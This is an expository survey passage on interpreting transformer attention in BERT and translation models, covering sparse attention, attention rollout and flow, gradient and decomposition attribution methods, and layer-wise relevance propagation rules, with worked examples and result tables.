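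In the English–German model, the encoder's heads split into two groups, one with *a* close to 2 and the other with *a* between 1 and 1.5, so training produced both sparse and dense attention. Most heads became denser early in training, and some later became sparser. In one second-layer head, *a* fell to about 1.3 but ended near 2, making the head one of the sparsest.

A head can concentrate its attention even when a is low, because any value of a allows this if the gaps between scores are large enough. One head with a = 1.05, which is almost softmax, gave 99.5% of its attention to the question mark when updating a question word.

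Ji and colleagues cite Correia and colleagues in support of their finding that deeper layers are sparser, but Correia and colleagues report that heads in the last layers tend to be denser than those in the first. The models differ in both task and attention function, so this neither contradicts nor confirms the results for BERT.

Gonçalves and colleagues applied entmax to BERT-like encoders. They continued the pre-training of RoBERTa-base and ModernBERT-base, a 2024 encoder that accepts up to 8,192 tokens, on 2 billion tokens of text. During the first half, they gradually raised entmax's parameter a from about 1 to its final value. The ModernBERT layers that restrict attention to nearby tokens kept softmax. For comparison, the researchers gave copies of both models the same extra training with softmax in every layer.

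| | Softmax | a = 1.5 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT: exact zeros in the layers with entmax | none | 95% | 99% |
| ModernBERT: GLUE average | 83.7 | 83.5 | 83.7 |
| RoBERTa: GLUE average | 83.9 | 83.9 | 83.0 |

Replacing softmax barely lowered ModernBERT's GLUE scores, even when 99% of attention values were zero. On four document retrieval tests, the version with a = 1.5 beat softmax by 0.7 to 7.6 points. These results are stronger evidence that encoders don't need dense attention than results from applying a threshold after training, because these models could adapt to sparse attention as they trained. However, the GLUE inputs were at most 128 tokens long, so those scores are weak evidence about long texts.

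Entmax weights must still sum to 1, so each token has to attend to something. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, dropped this requirement. They trained two existing decoders further with a gate on every pair of tokens in every head. Each gate multiplies its softmax weight by 1 when open or 0 when closed, without rescaling the other weights. The training objective penalised open gates as long as the model's loss stayed near a target slightly above its original value.

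GPT-2 ended with 0.22% of its gates open and a target loss of 3.50, compared with 3.48 before. OLMo-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, ended with 0.44% open and a target loss of 2.29, compared with 2.25. GPT-2 was trained here on sequences of 64 tokens, so each head had far fewer than one open gate per token on average. A head therefore usually adds nothing to a token, and no longer needs a separator or first token to absorb unused attention.

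## How information moves through the layers

An attention map shows how a head combines the vectors that enter its layer. In the first layer, each vector stands for a single token, so the map shows which words the head draws on. From the second layer on, each vector mixes information from several tokens. If "slept" drew heavily on "cat" in layer 1, a head in layer 2 that attends to "slept" also picks up information about "cat", but its map doesn't show this. The map also leaves out the residual connection, which lets a token keep most of its content even in a layer where it gives itself no attention. To find out which input words have contributed to a vector in a later layer, researchers have to combine all the layers up to that point.

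### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a way to do this using only attention weights. For each layer, attention rollout averages the maps of all the heads into one matrix A, whose row i holds the weights that token i gives. To represent the residual connection, it adds the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Halving the sum makes each row add up to 1 again:

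Â = ½A + ½I

Multiplying the matrices of all twelve layers gives the rollout:

R = Â₁₂ × Â₁₁ × … × Â₁

The entry Rᵢⱼ estimates how much of token i's final vector comes from input token j. Each path from j to i through the layers contributes the product of the weights along it, and Rᵢⱼ is the sum of these products.

Suppose a model has two layers and the input is "cat slept". The table gives invented attention weights, averaged over heads, before and after adding the residual.

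| Layer and token | Attention to "cat" | Attention to "slept" | "cat" with residual | "slept" with residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, "cat" | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Layer 1, "slept" | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Layer 2, "cat" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Layer 2, "slept" | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

After layer 2, the vector of "slept" consists of

"cat": 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.42
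"slept": 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.58

In layer 2, only 10% of the attention from "slept" goes to "cat", but the share of "cat" in the vector for "slept", as calculated by rollout, is 42%. Nearly all of that share entered the vector in layer 1.

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the most that could flow from an input token to a later position. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, up to 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45 could flow from "cat" to "slept", and up to 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.65 from "slept" to itself. These add up to more than 1 because each comes from a separate calculation. *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) keeps the maximum-flow calculation but allows capacities other than raw attention weights.

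To test both methods, Abnar and Zuidema trained a small encoder, with 6 layers of 8 heads, to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They measured each word's importance by replacing it with an "unknown" token and recording the change in the probability of the right answer. In the last layer, the classification token's raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these scores, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. In the first layer, where each vector still stands for one word, raw attention reached 0.69.

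These results did not carry over to BERT-like models. Abnar and Zuidema compared the methods with gradients in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 100 film reviews from SST-2. The correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

Several things that rollout leaves out could explain this. It ignores the lengths of the vectors that the weights multiply, so attention to [SEP] counts in full even where [SEP] adds almost nothing. It assumes that the heads and the residual connection contribute equally in every layer, and it leaves out layer normalisation and the feed-forward blocks. All its shares are positive, so it can't show one head cancelling what another adds. Abnar and Zuidema acknowledge making many simplifying assumptions.

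### Tracing words by gradient

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, used gradients, which take in every component of the network. Their method, hidden token attribution, measures how strongly a token's vector at some layer responds to small changes in each input vector. If eᵢ is the vector of token i at that layer and xⱼ is the input vector of token j, the contribution of j is

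cᵢⱼ = ‖∂eᵢ/∂xⱼ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂eᵢ/∂xₖ‖

The contributions to each vector sum to 1. Brunner and colleagues applied the method to pre-trained BERT-base on 408 sentence pairs from MRPC, which average about 53 tokens.

| After layer | Median contribution of a token's own word | Tokens to which another word contributes more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

If every word contributed equally, each would account for about 1.9% of the total. In the final layer, a token's own word still contributes more than five times that share, but almost nine tenths of the total comes from other words.

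A word can still be recovered from its final-layer vector even when its share is low. In a second experiment, Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to turn each final-layer vector back into its input vector, then looked for the closest match among the tokens of the same input. This recovered the right token 93% of the time. The input vectors include position as well as the word, so the map may rely partly on position. Brunner and colleagues think position is unlikely to explain the whole result, because other researchers had found that BERT discards much of the positional information after layer 3.

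Tokens mix information mostly with nearby tokens. Immediate neighbours contribute more per token than distant ones in every layer, although tokens more than ten positions away contribute more in later layers than in earlier ones. Nothing in BERT's design favours nearby words, so BERT must have learned this pattern from text.

Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, applied the same method to single heads, using pre-trained BERT-base and 1,800 MNLI inputs of at most 64 tokens. They first measured how much each vector entering a head contributed to its output. The correlation between these contributions and the attention weights was above 0.85 in 90% of heads. When they traced the outputs back to the input words instead, the correlation fell quickly with depth. After four layers it was below 0.5 for most heads, and in the last four layers the median was below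 0.25. Attention maps therefore show well which positions a head draws on, but in the upper layers they are a poor guide to which input words contribute to its output.

When Pascual and colleagues redrew examples of the five classes of attention map using contributions from input words, the vertical and diagonal lines largely faded. The blocks, which mark attention within one sentence of a pair, remained visible up to layer 4. The early layers therefore seem to gather information mainly within each sentence, and the later layers across the whole input.

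Heads in the early layers attend more to preceding tokens and heads in the later layers more to following ones, in German and Arabic versions of BERT as well as in English. The contributions of preceding and following words are much more even when traced back to the input, because the tokens that later heads attend to already contain information about the words before them. Pascual and colleagues suggest that BERT handles language from left to right, as people do, but the average direction of attention is weak evidence for this.

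They also argue that [SEP] stores general context, because heads that attend to it draw on words from the whole input. The no-op explanation could still hold despite this result, because the contributions are shares of a total and don't show how large the total is. If a head takes nearly everything from [SEP], and the [SEP] vector contains traces of every word, the shares will be spread across many words even when the head's output is tiny, so the result is compatible with short [SEP] vectors.

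The limit of 64 tokens comes from a mathematical result by Brunner and colleagues. Before the output projection, a head produces 64 numbers for each token. In an input of 128 tokens, it computes them using 128 attention weights. Keeping the 64 numbers the same and making the weights sum to 1 imposes at most 65 constraints, which leaves at least 63 degrees of freedom. Infinitely many sets of weights therefore produce the same output. When Brunner and colleagues subtracted the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, the peak of attention to [SEP] in the middle layers disappeared, which supports the no-op explanation. The alternative weights are mathematically possible, but the head's queries and keys may be unable to produce them.

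### Measuring the residual connection

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) extended their measure of vector length from single heads to the whole attention block in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*. The block adds the heads' outputs to the token's old vector and normalises the total. Normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's numbers, divides by their standard deviation and rescales each number. These steps can be applied to each part of the sum separately, using the standard deviation of the total, so the output is an exact sum of one vector per input token, plus a constant.

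For each token, Kobayashi and colleagues split this sum into the part from the token itself and the part from all the others, and defined the mixing ratio as

r = ‖part from other tokens‖ / (‖part from other tokens‖ + ‖part from the token itself‖)

The table shows the average ratio on 992 Wikipedia passages, in per cent, for calculations that take in more and more of the block.

| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
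|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Weights and vector lengths | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| Weights, and a residual of equal size (rollout) | 48.6 | 47.9 |
| Weights, lengths and the actual residual | 22.3 | 19.6 |
| Weights, lengths, actual residual and normalisation | 18.8 | 16.2 |

Rollout overstates the mixing in each layer of BERT-base by a factor of about 2.6, and the error compounds across layers. If every layer mixed by the average amount, and the mixing ratio is treated as a proportion of the vector's content, about 8% of the content (0.812¹²) would stay in place through all twelve layers, compared with 0.03% under rollout's assumption.

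Kobayashi and colleagues report a low mixing ratio, while Brunner and colleagues find that a token's own word contributes only 30.6% after the first layer. This apparent conflict arises partly because Brunner and colleagues add the sizes of the other tokens' contributions, while Kobayashi and colleagues add the vectors first and then measure the length of the sum, so vectors that point in different directions partly cancel. If 50 other tokens shared the remaining 69.4% equally and their vectors pointed in unrelated directions, the sum would have a length of about 0.10, and the mixing ratio would be about 24%. Among other differences, only Brunner and colleagues' gradient-based method includes the feed-forward blocks.

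In the middle and later layers, masked tokens have mixing ratios of 19% to 30%, compared with 15% to 20% for tokens overall. This makes sense because there is no word at a masked position to preserve.

Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that researchers can remove many heads with little loss because attention contributes so little. This may explain some of the results, but a small addition to a vector can still be essential. BERT-large, for example, could hardly answer any questions without its diagonal heads.

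### Decomposing the whole network

These measurements cover one layer at a time. In *GlobEnc*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) combined them across layers by replacing the attention weights in the rollout calculation with vector lengths. They also included the residual connection and normalisation that follow the feed-forward block, but left out most of the effect of the block itself. To test the result, they ranked the input words by their contribution to the final [CLS] vector and compared this with a ranking by gradient times input vector. The table gives average rank correlations for fine-tuned BERT-base.

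| What rollout multiplies | SST-2 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, equal residual (ordinary rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 |
| Attention weights, measured residual | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Vector lengths, equal residual | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Vector lengths, actual residual | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| The same, with the first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 |
| The same, with both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 |

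Ordinary rollout does worse on SST-2 than a random ranking would. Most of the improvement comes from including vector lengths and a realistic residual. The result in the fifth row is surprising because that method uses the exact decomposition of the attention block. Modarressi and colleagues found that the two normalisations have extreme weights of opposite sign in the same few dimensions, and they suspect that including only one leaves a distortion the other would cancel. An exact account of part of a layer can therefore be misleading about the whole layer. The test measures only agreement with gradients, which may also be wrong.

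Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, objected to using length because a long vector may point away from the output it helps to form. Their method, ALTI, scores each token's vector Tⱼ by how close it comes to the output y of the attention block. Distance here is the sum of absolute differences between the numbers, written ‖·‖₁:

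score of j = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − Tⱼ‖₁)

ALTI divides the scores by their sum and then multiplies the layers together, as rollout does. Suppose two tokens contribute the vectors (3, 3) and (0, −2), which add up to an output of (3, 1). The output's length, measured as the sum of absolute values, is 4. The first vector is at distance 2 from the output, so it scores 4 − 2 = 2. The second is at distance 6, which exceeds the output's length, so it scores 0. Ordinary vector length would give the second token a 32% share. ALTI gives it no share, although removing it would change the output.

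Both methods reduce each vector to a single number before moving on to the next layer. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) instead carries the vectors themselves through the network, keeping each token's vector as a sum of parts, one for every input word. The main obstacle is the nonlinear function in the feed-forward blocks, because applying it to each part and adding the results doesn't give the same answer as applying it to the sum. DecompX therefore multiplies every part by the same slope, the function's output divided by its input.

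A decomposition whose parts add up exactly doesn't necessarily give the effect of removing a word. For example, if two words contribute 3 and −2 to a function's input, the input is 1 and the output is about 0.84. Multiplying each contribution by the slope, 0.84, gives 2.52 and −1.68, which add up to the output. But without the second word the output would have been 3.00, so the word lowered it by 2.16, not 1.68.

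DecompX also passes the parts through the classifier on top of BERT. Each word then contributes positively or negatively to the score of each possible answer, and that score is the sum of the contributions. Leaving out the classifier step reduced the method's faithfulness more than leaving out the feed-forward blocks did.

Researchers usually test faithfulness by removing the words that a method ranks highest. If the prediction depends on those words, removing them should change it a lot. Ferrando and colleagues deleted up to half the tokens and measured how much the probability of the predicted class fell. Modarressi and colleagues replaced tokens with BERT's mask token, which was used in pre-training, and measured accuracy. The table shows results for BERT-base, averaged over different amounts of removal. Integrated gradients is a standard method that averages gradients as the input changes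 step by step from a neutral baseline to the actual text.

| Method | Fall in probability, SST-2 (higher is better) | Accuracy, SST-2 (lower is better) | Accuracy, MNLI (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.074 | – | – |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 67.1 | 48.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 64.5 | 40.8 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 57.7 | 45.9 |
| DecompX | – | 40.8 | 32.6 |

Rollout again comes last where it appears. The order of the other methods is less certain, since ALTI beat integrated gradients on SST-2 in both tests but lost to it on MNLI. ALTI gave more consistent rankings than the gradient methods across ten BERT models trained from different random starts.

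### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons mostly use decoders. *DePass* (2025) introduces a method that carries decomposed vectors through the network, as DecompX does, and compares it with rollout and gradient methods. When the researchers kept only the highest-ranked tokens, all the methods did about equally well, with the attention-based ones slightly ahead. They attribute the similar results partly to the test, since most methods find the few tokens needed for the answer.

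*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) reports that its own new method is more faithful than DePass, rollout, integrated gradients and the other methods it tested on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Results also depend heavily on the data. On the study's combined score, integrated gradients got 61.6 on SQuAD questions but 11.1 on film reviews.

Changing the input words normally changes the attention maps too, which could confound the results, so *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) held the maps at their original values. Several methods still identified the influential words better than raw attention did, which agrees with the results for BERT.

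*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) compares a version of ALTI with relevance propagation without removing words. It provides sentences annotated to show which words should determine the verb's form, and uses these annotations to test both methods. This avoids unnatural inputs but assumes that the model relies on the grammatically correct word.

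Rollout is still used despite its poor results on BERT. For example, *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) applies it alongside integrated gradients to sentiment classification.

### Attributing predictions to attention weights

The methods above score input words. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, scored the connections between tokens, which makes it possible to score heads as well. They fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI, RTE, SST-2 and MRPC. Their method takes one layer at a time, multiplies all its attention weights by a number t, and raises t from 0 to 1. If F(tA) is the probability of the correct answer at each point, the score of a single weight is

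Attr(αᵢⱼ) = αᵢⱼ ∫₀¹ ∂F(tA)/∂αᵢⱼ dt

In practice, Hao and colleagues average the gradient over 20 steps, with the weights at 5%, 10% and so on up to 100% of their actual values:

Attr(αᵢⱼ) ≈ (αᵢⱼ / 20) Σₖ ∂F(kA/20)/∂αᵢⱼ,  k = 1, …, 20

For an input of 128 tokens, this takes about a second on a V100 graphics card.

Averaging helps because the gradient at the actual weights can be close to zero even for a connection that matters. Suppose the probability depends on a single weight a through F = 1 − e^(−5a), and a is 0.8. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.8 raises the probability from 0 to 0.98. But the curve is almost flat at 0.8, so multiplying the weight by its gradient there gives a score of only 0.07. Averaging the gradient over 20 steps between 0 and 0.8 gives a score of 0.89. With the exact integral, the scores of a layer's weights add up to the difference between the model's output with normal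 attention and its output with that layer's attention weights set to zero.

The starting point and intermediate steps are artificial because their attention weights don't sum to 1, as softmax weights always do. Some of the gradients therefore describe the model under conditions that never occurred in training.

In one MNLI example, where the second sentence contradicts the first, a head gave [SEP] a lot of attention, but those connections had very low scores. The connections between "don't" in the first sentence and "I know" in the second had the highest scores.

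To show how information reaches the prediction, Hao and colleagues add up the scores of all the heads in each layer and build a tree:

1. In each layer below the last, keep only connections that score more than 40% of the highest score in that layer.
2. Put at the top the token whose connections to other tokens have the largest total score over all layers.
3. Go down from layer 11 to layer 1. Whenever a token in the tree has a kept connection to a token outside it, add the new token below.
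4. Link every token in the tree to [CLS].

Each token joins the tree only once, so the procedure leaves out most of the connections. The result is strictly a tree only if the final links to [CLS] are excluded.

One published tree is for a favourable review that begins "seldom has a movie so closely matched" and later praises the film for capturing "the spirit of a man". Information from the opening words collects at "has", and information from the end of the sentence collects at "spirit". Both then pass to "matched", the top of the tree, and on to [CLS]. This looks like a sensible analysis of the sentence, but the tree shows only which connections affected the answer, not what information they carried.

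The lengths of the connections in the trees partly agree with the gradient results. On SST-2, the connections get steadily longer with depth. On MNLI, they are short in the first two layers, short again in layers 6 to 8, and longest in the top three, where Hao and colleagues think the model compares the two sentences.

### From connections to heads

Hao and colleagues define a head's importance as its highest connection score in a text, averaged over 200 held-out examples. This favours heads with one strong connection over heads with many moderate ones. They removed heads in order from least to most important and compared the results with those from two other rankings. Ranking heads by the accuracy lost when each is removed alone did much worse. The other ranking used the gradient-based importance score of Michel and colleagues.

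The connection score was about as good as the gradient score overall and better when few heads remained. On MNLI with 10% of the heads left (about 14 of 144), accuracy was about 60% with the connection score and about 40% with the gradient score. Guessing gives about 33%, so the model pruned with the gradient score had lost nearly all of its ability. The chart's red line is the connection score according to the text, but the gradient score according to the caption, which lists the connection score as blue. The 60% and 40% figures come from the text, which names the methods, so they are right unless Hao and colleagues misread the chart.

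In a separate test, keeping only the two highest-scoring heads in each layer gave nearly 97% accuracy, well above what BERT-base usually achieves on these tasks. This is probably because the scores measure support for the correct answer, so choosing heads by score gives the model information about that answer. The result supports the ranking of the heads, but a model with 24 heads would not necessarily do as well on new texts.

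Hao and colleagues also compared the head scores across tasks. The scores for MNLI, RTE and MRPC were strongly correlated, while the important heads for SST-2 differed from those for RTE and MRPC. They conclude that fine-tuning adapts the same heads for similar tasks. The input format could also explain the pattern, because only SST-2 uses single sentences. Heads that compare two sentences would contribute little on such inputs, whatever the task. Testing a sentiment task with paired inputs, or an entailment-like task with single sentences, could distinguish between the two explanations.

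## Scoring heads by relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is older than Hao and colleagues' method and needs only one backward pass through the network. It starts with the score the model gave its prediction and divides it among the neurons (single numbers in the model's vectors) of the layer below, then the layer below that. Researchers developed LRP in 2015 to find which pixels led an image classifier to its answer. Voita and colleagues adapted it to rank the encoder heads of their translation models.

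### Dividing up a prediction

A translation model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the highest logit determines the prediction. LRP starts with that logit, f, and gives each neuron a relevance R. In every layer, the relevances must add up to the same total:

f = Σ R(neurons of the last layer) = … = Σ R(neurons of the first layer)

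This is the conservation principle. Suppose neuron v is a weighted sum of the neurons u′ in the layer below, with weights W. The share of v's relevance that goes to one of them, u, is its part of that sum:

w(u→v) = W(u,v) · u / Σ W(u′,v) · u′

A neuron usually feeds several neurons z in the layer above, so its relevance is the total of what it gets from each:

R(u) = Σ w(u→z) · R(z)

Voita and colleagues ignore nonlinear activation functions, so relevance passes through them unchanged.

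For example, suppose that heads A and B each output a single number, a = 2 and b = 1, and that the rest of the network is

z₁ = 3a − 2b = 6 − 2 = 4
z₂ = a + 2b = 2 + 2 = 4
f = z₁ + ½z₂ = 4 + 2 = 6

The score of 6 gives z₁ a relevance of 4 and z₂ a relevance of 2. The table shows how the rule passes these on to the heads.

| Neuron | Relevance | Share of A | Share of B | Relevance to A | Relevance to B |
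|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 4 | 6/4 = 150% | −2/4 = −50% | 6 | −2 |
| z₂ | 2 | 2/4 = 50% | 2/4 = 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | | | 7 | −1 |

Head B lowers z₁, so it gets a negative share there and ends with a relevance of −1. Head A gets 7, so the total is still 6. Removing B would raise the score by 1, to 7, which matches B's relevance. Relevance matches the effect of removal in any purely linear network, as *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out, but BERT and translation models are not linear.

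Contributions that nearly cancel produce very large shares. If B contributed −5.9 to z₁ instead of −2, z₁ would be 0.1, and the shares would be 6,000% and −5,900%. The shares do no harm here, because z₁ would have a relevance of only 0.1 to pass on. They become a problem when another rule gives a large relevance to a neuron whose value is close to zero. Many versions of LRP therefore add a small constant to the denominator.

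### From neurons to heads

For each token of the English sentence, an encoder head in these models outputs 64 numbers. Voita and colleagues add up the relevance of a head's neurons, normalise the result over the heads in the layer, and average it over all tokens the model generates on a held-out set. In the example, dividing by the layer's total would give A a score of 117% and B −17%.

Because of the normalisation, the scores can only rank heads within a layer. The heads of a layer share the relevance with the residual connection, which may carry most of it. The top head in one layer could therefore contribute less to the prediction than a low-ranked head in another.

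The scores are also computed for the model's prediction whether or not it is correct, so a head's high relevance can come partly from mistranslations. They are computed from a single logit, but probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a head that raised every logit equally would get relevance without affecting the translation. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* avoids this second problem in its test of verb agreement by dividing up the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verb.

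Confidence, the largest attention weight a head assigns from each token, averaged over tokens, is much simpler to compute than relevance because it needs only the attention maps. Voita and colleagues exclude attention to the end-of-sentence token, and excluding [SEP] in the same way would make a big difference in BERT. A head that gives 0.90 of its attention to [SEP] and 0.06 to a verb has a confidence of 0.90 if [SEP] counts and 0.06 if it doesn't. Unlike relevance, neither version reflects the vectors that the weights multiply or what later layers do with the result.

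### Results for translation encoders

Voita and colleagues published relevance scores for an English–Russian encoder trained on film subtitles and for English–German and English–French encoders trained on WMT data. In each layer, a few heads scored much higher than the rest.

They published confidence scores only for the English–Russian model. They judged that relevance and confidence agreed "to a reasonable extent" in that model, but did not report a correlation. Much of the agreement probably comes from the positional heads, most of which are both confident and relevant.

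The one clear exception was the rare-word head in the first layer, which had high relevance but low confidence. This may be because rare words have long value vectors, as they do in BERT, so even a moderate attention weight adds a lot to the head's output. Voita and colleagues did not measure vector lengths.

In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) object that this analysis stopped at the heads rather than continuing to the input words, and that it did not test the relevance scores directly. Stopping early doesn't change a head's score, because relevance reaches the head before it reaches the layers below. The lack of a direct test is a more serious weakness. Voita and colleagues' pruning experiments check the scores only indirectly, since the pruning method learned which heads to keep without using the scores.

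All these results concern translation encoders. The studies of relevance propagation in BERT described below score input words rather than heads. Chefer and colleagues calculate relevance for every head in BERT-base, but they average it over the heads to get a score for each word. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) keeps only the relevance that passes through heads already labelled as syntactic or positional. Because this method assumes that the labelled heads are the important ones, it can't show that they are important.

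### Where the original rule breaks down

The rule for weighted sums assumes that the weights are fixed, but a head computes its attention weights from the input. Suppose an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 8 to give 4. Treating either factor as fixed assigns all the relevance to the other, so applying the rule both ways assigns the relevance twice. Chefer and colleagues prove that conservation holds when a network adds two computed quantities but generally fails when it multiplies two matrices.

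For products of single numbers, Voita and colleagues' appendix gives a separate rule that divides the relevance in proportion to the factors:

w(u→v) = u / Σ u′

In the example, the value would get 8/8.5, or 94%, and the attention weight 6%, although setting either to zero would make the product zero. If the value were −0.5, the factors would sum to zero, so the shares would be undefined.

Softmax causes a different problem. If all the attention scores are zero, each of n tokens still gets a weight of 1/n, so there is an output to explain but no input to attribute it to. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) shows that passing relevance straight through softmax can assign relevance to a score of exactly zero, which the next step then divides by. In one example from a language model, this produced relevances as large as 10¹⁵, while two other methods kept them between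 −4 and 4. Achtibat and colleagues assume that the 2017 method on which Voita and colleagues based their rules also passes relevance straight through softmax. Voita and colleagues do not mention any instability in their six-layer encoders.

Layer normalisation can make relevance vanish. In a linear network, multiplying each neuron by the gradient of the score gives the same relevances as LRP, and this is a common shortcut. But doubling all the numbers in a vector leaves the normalised vector almost unchanged, so the gradient in that direction is close to zero. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, prove that the fraction of relevance that gets through is

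1 − Var / (Var + ε)

where Var is the variance of the numbers and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, only a millionth of the relevance survives a single normalisation, and BERT-base has two in each of its twelve layers.

Ali and colleagues also show that the shortcut breaks conservation in attention heads. The error depends on the covariance between the attention scores and the vectors they weight. That covariance is unlikely to be zero, because the head computes the scores from those same vectors.

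### Rules designed for transformers

When the network combines two quantities, Chefer and colleagues restore conservation by rescaling the relevance of each so that the two totals add up to the relevance that came in. This also keeps relevances from becoming very large at the residual connection, where large values can cancel. For example, if 1,000 and −999 add up to 1, and that 1 has a relevance of 1, the original rule gives them relevances of 1,000 and −999. Rescaling gives each a relevance of about 0.5, but this turns the second quantity's negative relevance positive.

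The method then multiplies each head's relevance by the gradient of its attention weights, keeps only the positive results and combines the layers as rollout does. Chefer and colleagues tested it on a BERT-base model fine-tuned to classify film reviews. Its relevance scores matched the passages that human readers had marked as reasons for the rating better than rollout, raw attention and earlier versions of LRP did. The test measures agreement with human readers, whose reasons may not be the ones BERT relied on. Because the method drops negative values, it also can't show evidence against a prediction.

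Ali and colleagues chose a simpler solution. After the model has made its prediction, they treat the attention weights and the divisor in layer normalisation as constants. Both operations are then linear, and the original rule applies. For a head, with attention weights αᵢⱼ from token i to token j, it becomes

R(xⱼ) = Σᵢ [αᵢⱼxⱼ / Σₖ αᵢₖxₖ] · R(yᵢ)

where yᵢ is the weighted sum for token i, and the rule applies to each number in the vectors separately. In code, it is enough to block the gradient through the constants and multiply gradient by input as usual.

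To test the two changes, Ali and colleagues replaced every word of a text with an "unknown" token and then restored the words, starting with the most relevant. A good ranking makes the probability of the correct class rise early, and the table shows the average of this probability as the words were restored.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 |
| Attention rollout | 0.713 | 0.738 |
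| Gradient × input | 0.847 | 0.920 |
| With constant attention weights | 0.855 | 0.911 |
| With constant normalisation | 0.907 | 0.935 |
| With both | 0.908 | 0.939 |

Almost all the improvement comes from the treatment of layer normalisation. These models used BERT's tokenizer and initial word vectors but were not BERT-base, and they reached only 81.3% accuracy on SST-2.

Because the method holds attention weights constant, no relevance reaches the queries and keys. A head's score therefore does not count information it supplies that helps determine where later heads attend, so a head that mainly does this can rank too low.

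AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, does send relevance to the queries and keys. It splits the relevance of each product equally between the attention weight and the value. The attention weight's half then passes through the softmax to the scores s:

R(sⱼ) = sⱼ · (R(αⱼ) − αⱼ Σₖ R(αₖ))

In "the cat slept", the scores for "slept" were 2 for "cat", 1 for "slept" and 0 for "the", which gave weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the weight for "cat" has a relevance of 1 and the other weights have none, the score for "cat" gets a relevance of 0.67, the score for "slept" gets −0.24 and the score for "the" gets 0. The remaining relevance, more than half of the total, stays with the softmax as a kind of constant term. AttnLRP gives up strict conservation at this step to avoid the huge values described above.

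Achtibat and colleagues tested the method on larger models, but not on BERT, by removing words in order of relevance. For next-word prediction on Wikipedia with Llama-2-7B, AttnLRP scored 10.93, the constant-attention rule 7.85 and rollout −3.49 (higher is better).

### Which rule works on BERT

Two studies from 2025 compared the rules on BERT-base. You et al. fine-tuned the model on two sets of film reviews, SST and IMDB, then hid one token at a time and correlated the change in the prediction's logit with the relevance scores. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* instead checked how high each method ranked the subject of a verb when BERT had chosen the right verb form. A score of 1 means the subject always came first, and a subject in second place counts as 0.5.

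| Method | Correlation with removal, SST | Correlation with removal, IMDB | Rank score of the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with constant attention | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.637 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.705 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | – |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | – |
| Gradient | – | – | 0.718 |
| Gradient × input | – | – | 0.316 |
| Random | – | – | 0.149 |

The simpler rule predicts the effect of removing a word much better on SST, but AttnLRP is better at finding the subject. The plain gradient is slightly better than AttnLRP at finding the subject, although it doesn't divide up the prediction. You et al. also removed words cumulatively, in order of relevance. AttnLRP was slightly ahead on SST and the constant-attention rule on IMDB.

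You et al. then switched off AttnLRP's softmax rule in only some layers. The scores' agreement with removal improved most in the middle and later layers. They link this to flatter attention in several of those layers, where the softmax rule should be least accurate. The flatter attention is hard to reconcile with Ji et al.'s finding that BERT's attention is most concentrated in the middle layers, though the two studies used differently trained models.

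The best rule also depends on the model. On the verb test, the constant-attention rule beat AttnLRP in GPT-2 small (0.706 against 0.634), but AttnLRP did far better in Llama-3.2-1B (0.814 against 0.533). The researchers could not explain the difference. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) tests combinations of rules on each of three architectures and chooses the most faithful combination for each. The chosen combination included the AttnLRP rule for two of the three.

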